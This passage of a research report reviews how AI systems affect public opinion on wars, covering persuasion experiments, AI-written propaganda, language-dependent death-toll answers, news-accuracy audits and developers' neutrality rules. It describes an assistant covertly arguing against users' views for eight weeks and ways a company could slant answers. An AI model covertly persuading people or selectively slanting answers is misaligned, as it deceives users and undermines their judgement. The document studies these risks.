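After the conversation, 33% of these participants had moved closer to the middle, compared with 9% in the control group. Most people in both groups did not change their answer. Liberals' average support fell from 4.70 to 4.53, and conservatives' rose from 2.84 to 2.95. These shifts nearly cancel out, so a pollster who looked only at the overall average could have missed them.

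The effect was still detectable a month later among the 70% who answered a follow-up survey, which Walter had disguised as an unrelated study. But the control group also talked to an AI system, which Walter had told to make people more confident in their existing views. Some of them might have moved towards the middle if the discussion had been neutral, so the experiment may overstate the effect of the arguments.

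The experiment also provides little evidence about the effect of deaths. The model could argue that "the dying has to end", but Walter's list of arguments included no death toll. The financial figures were mixed with arguments about nuclear escalation, trade and Russian atrocities, so the result can't show how much the cost of the war mattered.

Walter found no significant effect on whether people copied a message to send to Congress, though very few people copied one. Other experiments have found that AI conversations can change behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on actions such as signing petitions. In the 2026 study with debaters, AI systems were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children.

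### Arguments about defence spending

Wise and colleagues tested opinions on the American defence budget in 2024. The 336 participants rated their preferred spending from 1 (substantially decrease) to 8 (substantially increase) before and after a conversation with one of three AI systems. All three systems used the same accurate facts, but one argued for lower spending, one for higher, and one stayed neutral.

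| The system's position | Average change in preferred spending |
|---|---|
| Lower spending | −0.44 |
| Neutral | −0.25 |
| Higher spending | +0.18 |

Only the argument for higher spending had a clearly different effect from the neutral conversation. People who discussed the budget with the neutral system also tended to want less spending afterwards, so comparing answers before and after the argument for cuts would have exaggerated its effect.

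Wise and colleagues also report a backfire effect, but the evidence for it is weak. They count 12 of 35 conservatives as favouring higher spending after hearing the case for cuts, compared with 9 of 35 after the neutral conversation. A difference of three people is too small to establish an effect that larger studies of corrections have rarely found. About a third of recruits also dropped out or completed too little of the task.

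### Propaganda about wars

There is more evidence on war-related articles written by AI, which people read without being able to reply. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) started with six articles from covert campaigns probably linked to Iran or Russia, most of them about the war in Syria, American drone strikes or sanctions. The team had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, write new articles making the same points, and tested both sets on 8,221 Americans in December 2021.

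Among people who had not read an article on a topic, 24.4% agreed with the article's main claim, compared with 43.5% of those who read an AI-written version and 47.4% of those who read the original. One of the claims was that most American drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians.

These effects are much larger than those in the casualty experiments, which measured something different. Here, participants said whether they agreed with a claim they had just read, and many probably had no earlier opinion about it. Someone could accept the claim about drone strikes and still support the strikes.

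Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied DC Weekly, a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. In September 2023 it stopped copying other sites' stories and began using AI to rewrite them. The team showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine from before and after the change. Both sets persuaded readers, and the difference in persuasiveness could be due to chance. But the site's daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level after it began using AI.

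### A conversation and a single figure

The table compares the effects of AI persuasion with those of casualty information in earlier experiments. It gives the size of each effect, regardless of direction, as a percentage of the answer scale's length.

| What people received | Opinion measured | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| The number of American troops killed in Afghanistan (Fetzer and colleagues) | Troop levels | 4–7% |
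| 50,000 expected civilian deaths instead of 50 (Johns and Davies, American respondents) | Air strikes on Iran | 6% |
| An article about civilian casualties in Ukraine (Kraitzman and colleagues) | American support for Ukraine | 4% |
| A 200-word message from GPT-4.5 (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) | British political issues | 7% |
| A conversation with GPT-4.5 (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) | British political issues | 10.5% |

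The conversation had the largest effect, but only about twice that of some casualty figures. This rough comparison probably favours the AI system, which was told to persuade and could use any argument, while most people in the Afghanistan experiment read one number with no argument. Many of the British issues were also less familiar than a war.

In principle, a conversation could address several reasons why people keep their opinions of a war after learning its death toll. An AI system can ask someone how many deaths they think there have been, correct the guess, and then offer the source, comparison or evidence of success that answers that person's objection.

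The British experiments don't show how much of the advantage comes from answering people's objections and how much comes from presenting more facts, since a nine-minute conversation contains many more facts than a 200-word message. Giving the models information about each participant in advance added only 0.4 points on average, which suggests that tailoring arguments to a person's background matters little. Replying to an objection someone has just raised could still matter more.

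*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models shifted attitudes sharply when told to argue for a side, but did not detectably move people towards the models' own leanings when they only discussed a topic. An AI system that only explains a war's costs might therefore change opinions much less than the persuasion experiments suggest.

### When human messages do as well

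Conversational AI doesn't always persuade better than people or plain text. In Walter's second experiment, Americans who held a clear view on immigration talked to GPT-4o, talked to a person who could earn a bonus for persuading them, or read a list of arguments. GPT-4o and the human persuaders had the same list. The three methods didn't differ significantly in how close participants ended up to the middle position, though participants enjoyed the AI conversation most.

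In that experiment, people who heard more arguments from the AI system changed their views less, which seems to contradict the British finding about facts. This may be because people who weren't convinced kept objecting, so the system gave them more arguments. Walter's system also worked from a fixed list, whereas the British models could keep adding new facts.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) also found no distinguishable difference between the effects of an AI system and a video of a human advocate, both arguing in favour of immigration. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review of the field, cites a study in which AI-written arguments on policy issues were about as persuasive as human-written ones. These results don't necessarily conflict with the debaters' defeat in the 2026 experiments, because those experiments used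 newer models and compared live text conversations, in which writing quickly is an advantage.

People may also resist an AI system they think is politically biased. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found in an experiment with 2,144 people that ChatGPT was less able to correct misconceptions about economic policy when people had been warned that it was biased. Similar warnings seem likely in wartime, when each side has reason to discredit unwelcome figures on the war's costs.

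### Persuasion in everyday use

Nearly all of these experiments paid people to take part and gave them a political topic to discuss. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain points out that the election study relied on volunteers and did not measure real votes. Participants also knew that the AI system would try to persuade them. They still engaged with the discussion. In the British experiments, people continued for an average of seven exchanges, although they could have stopped after two and still been paid.

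In the summer of 2026, Velez and colleagues gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose AI assistant and let them choose their own topics. For eight weeks, some used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group used an ordinary version and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

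| | Eight weeks of occasional arguments | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 point (could be chance) | 21 points |

The assistant raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered the topic. The views of those who did encounter it moved only slightly more. In a typical conversation where the topic arose, the assistant said about 54 words about the policy, which is closer to a statistic in a news story than to a debate. In a typical openly persuasive conversation, it said about 212.

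The researchers chose basic income partly because it is easy to bring into conversations about work and money. A war fits naturally into fewer conversations. The United States was fighting Iran during the experiment, but only 0.7% of conversations on the platform were about that war. Velez and colleagues expect that those who raise politics with an AI system are often the most politically engaged people, whose opinions tend to be the hardest to change.

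## AI systems as a public source on wars

In most of those experiments, researchers told an AI system which side to argue for. Ordinary users simply ask a question, such as how many people an airstrike killed. The answer depends on the text the system learned from and what it finds on the web, and can also depend on the language of the question.

### Death tolls in different languages

Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025), in *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, asked GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, how many people died in each of 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurds. They asked each question 50 times in the attacker's language and 50 times in the language of the people attacked.

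The model's death tolls for the strikes averaged 34% lower in Hebrew than in Arabic, and 33% lower in Turkish than in Kurdish. In Hebrew and Turkish, the attackers' languages, the model was also much more likely to deny that a strike had happened or to describe a different event. When asked in Turkish about Turkish strikes, it often described how Kurdish militants killed 13 Turkish captives in a cave. If denials and descriptions of other events count as zero deaths, the gap grows to more than 50%.

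The higher figures were less accurate on average. Arabic news reports of the Israeli strikes agreed well with international counts, and the model's figures were higher than the news reports in both languages, apparently because it gave the tolls of deadlier strikes or running totals instead. When the model gave a number, it was therefore closer to the reported toll, on average, in Hebrew than in Arabic, but people who asked in Hebrew were more likely to be told that nothing had happened.

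A gap of a third in the death toll would probably change few opinions by itself. Johns and Davies' results for Americans imply a change of about 0.02 points on their 0–6 scale of support. An answer that denies a strike happened could matter more. So could the way an answer describes the dead, although personal details changed people's feelings more than their judgements in Johns and Davies' experiments. When Steinert and Kazenwadel asked what had happened in the Israeli strikes, answers in Arabic mentioned civilian casualties more than twice as often as answers in Hebrew, and killed children six times as often.

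A small test of GPT-4 on ten strikes from each conflict showed the same pattern. Today's chatbots usually search the web before answering, so the gap may now be smaller or larger.

### Leanings on Ukraine, Iran and Gaza

Newer models still give different answers in different languages. In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) had recent versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini rate their agreement with ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements about the war in Ukraine, in 112 languages. The table shows average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones, so −100 would mean complete agreement with Ukraine's side and complete disagreement with Russia's.

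| Language of the statements | Balance |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian | −70 |
| Swedish | −54 |
| Russian | −45 |
| Mandarin Chinese | −43 |
| Sango (Central African Republic) | −27 |

The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language. This isn't necessarily a bias, because some of the statements concern matters such as recognised borders, where the two sides' claims are not equally strong. The differences between languages are harder to defend, because the statements had the same content. These differences also correspond to political differences between countries. Among 41 donor countries, those whose languages produced more pro-Ukrainian ratings had given Ukraine more aid relative to the size of their economies, with a correlation of −0.71.

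Chupilkin suggests that each side's wartime messages have spread into many languages and then into the text that models learn from, but he did not trace any message along this route. People in Poland may simply write more in favour of Ukraine than people in Algeria do. A model may also give middling ratings in a language with little written text, such as Sango, because it handles the language badly.

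Models also lean towards one side in other conflicts. *Poli-Bias* (2026) tested them on invented disputes and found that they treated Israel more favourably than Iran, Ukraine more favourably than Russia, and the United States more favourably than China. Some of the measured lean came from the AI system that judged the answers, because the lean towards Israel over Iran shrank when that system could not see the countries' names. There was no reliable lean between Israel and Palestine, because a different scoring method reversed the result.

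A model's answers can favor one side in a war and still describe the other as winning. *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (2026) measured the language four models used about the fighting in Ukraine. The ratio of success words to failure words was between 7 and 14 to one for Russia and about 1.4 to 2.5 to one for Ukraine. The models wrote this way even when they predicted that Russia would not make the gains in question, and they discussed the consequences of Russian success but never those of Ukrainian success. If Gelpi and colleagues are right about how expected success affects support, this wording could affect support for aid to Ukraine more than any casualty figure, though nobody has tested that on readers.

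### Errors in answers about the news

The European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is one of the largest international audits of AI answers about the news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers, serious sourcing problems in 31% and major inaccuracies in 20%, according to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*. One answer to the German broadcaster DW named Jens Stoltenberg as head of NATO after Mark Rutte had replaced him.

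AI systems did much better in a February 2026 test. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC stories in six languages. The four best chatbots answered more than 90% correctly. The two studies' results are compatible because the broadcasters marked whole answers, including the sources, while the chatbots in the later test only had to pick one of five options. Scores fell by about a sixth on average when the chatbots had to answer in their own words.

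Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, averaging 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. When asked in Hindi, they cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. In all languages, most errors came from finding the wrong page or none, and few came from misreading the right one. This is a concern for wars because the best reporting on a strike may be in a local language. The test ended six days before the attack on Iran, so it doesn't show how well chatbots perform in the first days of a major war.

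With web search switched off, the study's chatbots still chose the right option 51% to 61% of the time, although the events had happened after their training ended. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time, so a model can often guess a plausible answer, and sometimes a correct one, without having seen the news. When a question contained a false detail, systems that had scored 88% to 96% on ordinary questions scored only 19% to 70%, and the worst accepted the false detail 64% of the time. Someone who asks why a strike killed 400 people, when it killed 40, may therefore get an explanation that accepts the false figure.

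Chatbots have done reasonably well on deliberate falsehoods about wars, which are a harder test. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, wrote 30 questions based on false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. All six chatbots rejected the premise of a question about why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled. Across all the questions, the chatbots debunked the false story about three quarters of the time, and they left it unchallenged less often than a page of ordinary search results did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both the chatbots and the ordinary results.

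Accuracy also varied by language in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), which tested 11 chatbots on ten false pro-China claims, some of them about the Iran war. The chatbots repeated the claims in 24% of answers in English and 33% in Mandarin. For claims about the West, including those about the Iran war, the rates were 15% in English and 25% in Mandarin.

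These tests ask only about false stories, so they exaggerate how often people encounter falsehoods, an objection Google made to NPR's test. Publishing a correction doesn't always stop models from giving false answers. Several models gave Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, misinformation about false claims circulating online, both before and after it had written about them.

### Who uses AI for news

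Few people depend on chatbots for news. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 10% of people in its international survey used them for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, but only 1% called them their main source. According to Press Gazette, chatbot use for news is not rising in Britain or the United States. The figures cover standalone chatbots, not AI summaries in search results.

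Young people are more likely than old people to use chatbots for news (17% of the youngest group and 5% of the oldest). Use is also high among people who are extremely interested in news (19%) and those who call themselves very left-wing (16%) or very right-wing (15%). People extremely interested in news already have a great deal of information, and those at the political extremes have firm opinions, so learning a war's death toll is unlikely to change either group's views. Young people may have more to learn. In Pew's June 2005 poll, people under 30 were much less likely than people over 50 to know how many Americans had died in Iraq.

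People who use chatbots for news most often ask follow-up questions (42% of users), and a third ask whether a source is reliable. In the 27 countries with data on this, about 9% of people used chatbots for news and 4% of people said they always or often clicked through to the original source, so more than half of the users don't do so regularly. Among chatbot users, 44% trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of everyone else.

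### Predictions from the war studies

None of these surveys or audits measured support for a war. The studies of deaths, money and persuasion suggest what effect accurate AI answers would have on it, but each prediction has a weakness.

Accurate information about costs should hardly change average support for a war that has lasted for years. Berinsky found no effect when he told Americans the death toll in Iraq, and on Mueller's curve each further death reduces support by less. But most correction experiments have been too small to detect a shift of 3 points, so there could still be an effect large enough to decide a close vote. The American toll in Afghanistan also seems to have shifted opinion slightly in the war's nineteenth year.

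Chatbots' answers should matter more in the first weeks of a war, when fewer people have made up their minds and a president has less competition from other sources of information. Iran doesn't fit this prediction well, because nearly half of Americans opposed using force a week before the attack and the parties were already far apart. Early answers are also the most likely to be wrong or incomplete, because little reporting exists yet. Accurate answers could also raise support if the toll is lower than people feared.

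Accurate information about a war probably affects independents more than loyal partisans, who in one experiment reacted to casualties only when their own party seemed divided. But independents are a small group once pollsters count people who lean towards a party as partisans, and the Reuters Institute's figures suggest that people in the political middle use chatbots for news less than those at the extremes.

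Large errors leave more room for correction, but Americans were most wrong about Iraqi civilian deaths, which seemed to matter less to them than the deaths of their own soldiers. Correcting a large error about something people give little weight can change their support less than correcting a modest error about something they care about, such as whether the war is being won. Correcting large errors is therefore more likely to change what people believe about a war than whether they support it.

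A death toll alone should have little effect on support for a war, since few people can say whether 1,464 deaths is a lot. Even an AI system trying to persuade people had almost no effect when it wrote only a few dozen words on the subject in passing. But a chatbot usually adds a comparison, and the user can ask for another. Two accurate answers with the same death toll could have opposite effects, depending on which earlier war each one compares it with.

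News of deaths could also raise support when the victims are allies and someone else is killing them. Support rose when Americans read about Ukrainian civilian deaths, although anger at Russia may have mattered more than the number killed. That result is poor evidence about Gaza, where an American ally carried out the strikes. In the experiment with invented wars, civilian casualties caused by an ally had no detectable effect.

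### An illustration of effect, reach and fading

An AI system's effect on national opinion also depends on how many people it reaches and how long the change lasts:

**lasting national change = share of the public reached × change among those reached × share of the change that remains**

The table shows three cases. The numbers are invented, except for the 40%, which is close to the share of the effect that remained a month after people talked to GPT-4o in the British experiments.

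| | A few people ask | Half the country asks | Half the country gets one-sided answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the public reached in a month | 2% | 50% | 50% |
| Fall in support among those reached | 3 points | 3 points | 10 points |
| National fall at first | 0.06 points | 1.5 points | 5 points |
| National fall a month later, with 40% remaining | 0.02 points | 0.6 points | 2 points |

The 2% would result if a tenth of the public used chatbots for news and a fifth of those users asked about the war's cost that month. If a different 2% asked every month, and each group's change in support shrank each month to 40% of its previous size, the total change would level off at 0.1 points (0.06 ÷ 0.6), which is too small for any poll to detect.

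The first column is closest to the present. The third is probably too pessimistic, because a 10-point change is typical of long persuasive conversations about issues less familiar than a war. It is also based on the assumption that everyone gets answers slanted in the same direction. If half the users had a system that argued for the war and the other half had one that argued against it, national support might not change, while the two sides moved further apart.

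### True figures that mislead

Walter's AI system had two true descriptions of the cost of American aid to Ukraine, one for each side, and either could mislead on its own. True cost figures can also mislead when an answer omits other information people need to judge a war.

An AI system's answer may leave out what the war achieves. An answer about the war with Iran could give the Pentagon's figure of $48.3 billion and the 18 American deaths without saying whether the strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme. Another could describe the damage to the programme and omit the financial cost. Neither answer would contain a false statement, but the first would leave out what matters most to people who judge a war by its prospects of success.

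The harms of not fighting are easier to forget because nobody counts them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that resisting an invasion would kill 20,000 people and that the occupation after a surrender would kill 15,000. Resisting would then lead to 5,000 more deaths than surrendering. If a settlement were available that would lead to only 1,000 deaths, fighting would lead to 19,000 more deaths than settling. The war's toll is 20,000 in both cases, so people can't decide whether to fight from the toll alone. Ukrainians facing a Russian-controlled government may also care about things that no death toll measures.

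An AI system's answer about a war's costs can still be unfair even if it also covers the war's benefits and the alternatives to fighting. Journalists can count the dead, but the number of lives a war saves has to be estimated, often by the government that chose to fight. Giving both figures equal space may make the estimate look as reliable as the count. A better answer would say where each figure came from and how much experts disagree about it.

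The data an AI system draws on may not show how uncertain a death toll is. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), whose records Steinert and Kazenwadel used to choose the airstrikes for their study, gives a low, a best and a high estimate of the deaths in each event. *The underreported death toll of wars* (2024) shows that in 76% of nearly 294,000 events all three are the same number, because only one trusted estimate exists. A chatbot that accurately repeated the range for these events would report no uncertainty, even though the single source may be wrong. For disputed totals such as Iraq's, choosing one estimate over another can change the answer severalfold.

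The position of a caveat also matters, because a reader who stops before reaching it may believe a false claim. When asked about a false story that 20,000 Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, Meta AI presented it as a report in a French magazine and only added in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

### Slanted answers

A government can influence what AI systems tell people without controlling the companies that make them. Lin and Blachez describe a 2026 study in *Nature* of a widely used set of training text. Almost a quarter of the material on Chinese leaders and institutions overlapped substantially with phrasing from state-coordinated media. According to NPR, the researchers also found that AI systems gave more favourable answers about the government when asked in Chinese than in English, and that a similar pattern held for other countries with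 little press freedom. A state that publishes large amounts of text in its own language giving its version of a war may therefore reach, through AI systems, people who never read its newspapers.

A government that does control the companies can also keep facts out of their chatbots' answers. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, found that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk false pro-China claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones, mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer. In wartime, a chatbot declining to give a death toll would have much the same effect as Russia's decision to stop publishing one.

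A company could slant answers through a model's training, its instructions or its list of approved websites. The persuasion experiments leave little doubt that models can argue effectively for whichever side they are told to support. A slant made entirely of true statements would be especially hard to catch. NPR and NewsGuard tested whether chatbots repeated false stories, so a system that always gave the financial cost of one government's wars but not of another's would pass.

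One reason not to overstate the danger is that an assistant that covertly argued about basic income for eight weeks barely changed anyone's views. Another is that people can compare chatbots, and Suzgun and colleagues found that different systems drew on noticeably different sources even for the same events. But the basic income result may not carry over to wars, because someone who asks directly about a war is paying more attention than someone who comes across an argument while planning a budget. And if most users turned to two or three systems, one company's decision could reach more people than a newspaper's editorial line does.

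Auditors could look for selective accuracy by comparing answers. *Poli-Bias* swaps the countries' roles in an invented dispute and checks whether their treatment changes. To test cost figures, auditors could ask the same questions about wars fought by friendly and hostile governments, in several languages, and count how often the answers include the benefits, the alternatives and the range of estimates. The wars would have to be similar enough that a fair answer would treat them alike, which is easier to arrange with invented wars.

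### The case for neutral answers

Accurate answers could improve people's judgement of a war even if support stayed the same. Someone who still backs a war after learning its toll, aims and prospects has a better reason for that view than someone who guessed. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) suggests that people who ask a chatbot need not end up knowing less than people who search for themselves.

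AI systems can also supply information that newspapers often leave out. The *New York Times* seldom gave a running total of war deaths, but anyone can ask a chatbot for one, then ask who counted the dead and which deaths are missing from the count. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, told NPR about a conspiracy theory whose only published rebuttal was in Turkish. An AI tool found the rebuttal and summarised it. English-language readers have rarely had that kind of access to reporting from the country where a war is happening.

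Knowing more about a war doesn't guarantee that people will agree more about it. During the Iraq war, the Americans who knew the most were also the best at interpreting the facts to suit their party. A user can ask a neutral AI system only for comparisons that favour one side and still get accurate answers. Such a system would probably most benefit people who have a question but no firm opinion, and there are more of them at the start of a war than later.

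### Developers' rules on political topics

Developers partly decide what counts as neutral. OpenAI pointed NPR to a passage in its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, which tells them to use "evidence-based information from reliable sources" and to emphasise the positions with "the strongest scientific support". An Anthropic spokesperson told NPR that Claude is designed to give accurate and balanced information and to note when claims are disputed or a source has a particular viewpoint. This statement describes the product rather than a published rule, so the two are only loosely comparable.

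OpenAI's sentence and Anthropic's description would often lead to the same answer. Both support telling a user that Russia, not Ukraine, shelled the monastery. They could differ on the Iraqi death toll, where a system that followed OpenAI's sentence might start with the best-supported estimate and one built to Anthropic's description might start with the dispute. Starting with the estimate gives people a usable number but may hide how contested it is, while starting with the dispute is more candid but can make a weak survey look as good as a strong one.

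Other companies emphasise which sources their systems use. Mistral told Lin and Blachez that it filters disinformation out of its training data and blocks untrustworthy websites, and Meta told NPR that it filters its models' training data. In wartime, the choice of sources matters as much as any rule about balance, because blocking a belligerent's state media removes much propaganda but sometimes also the only available account of events on that side of the front.

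Scientific evidence can help settle how many people a war has killed, but not whether the war was worth it, because that depends partly on how much someone values independence, security or the lives of foreigners. An AI system can still identify which parts of the question evidence could answer. Neither company's statement settles whether someone who asks only about a war's costs should also hear what the war achieved and what the alternative might have been.
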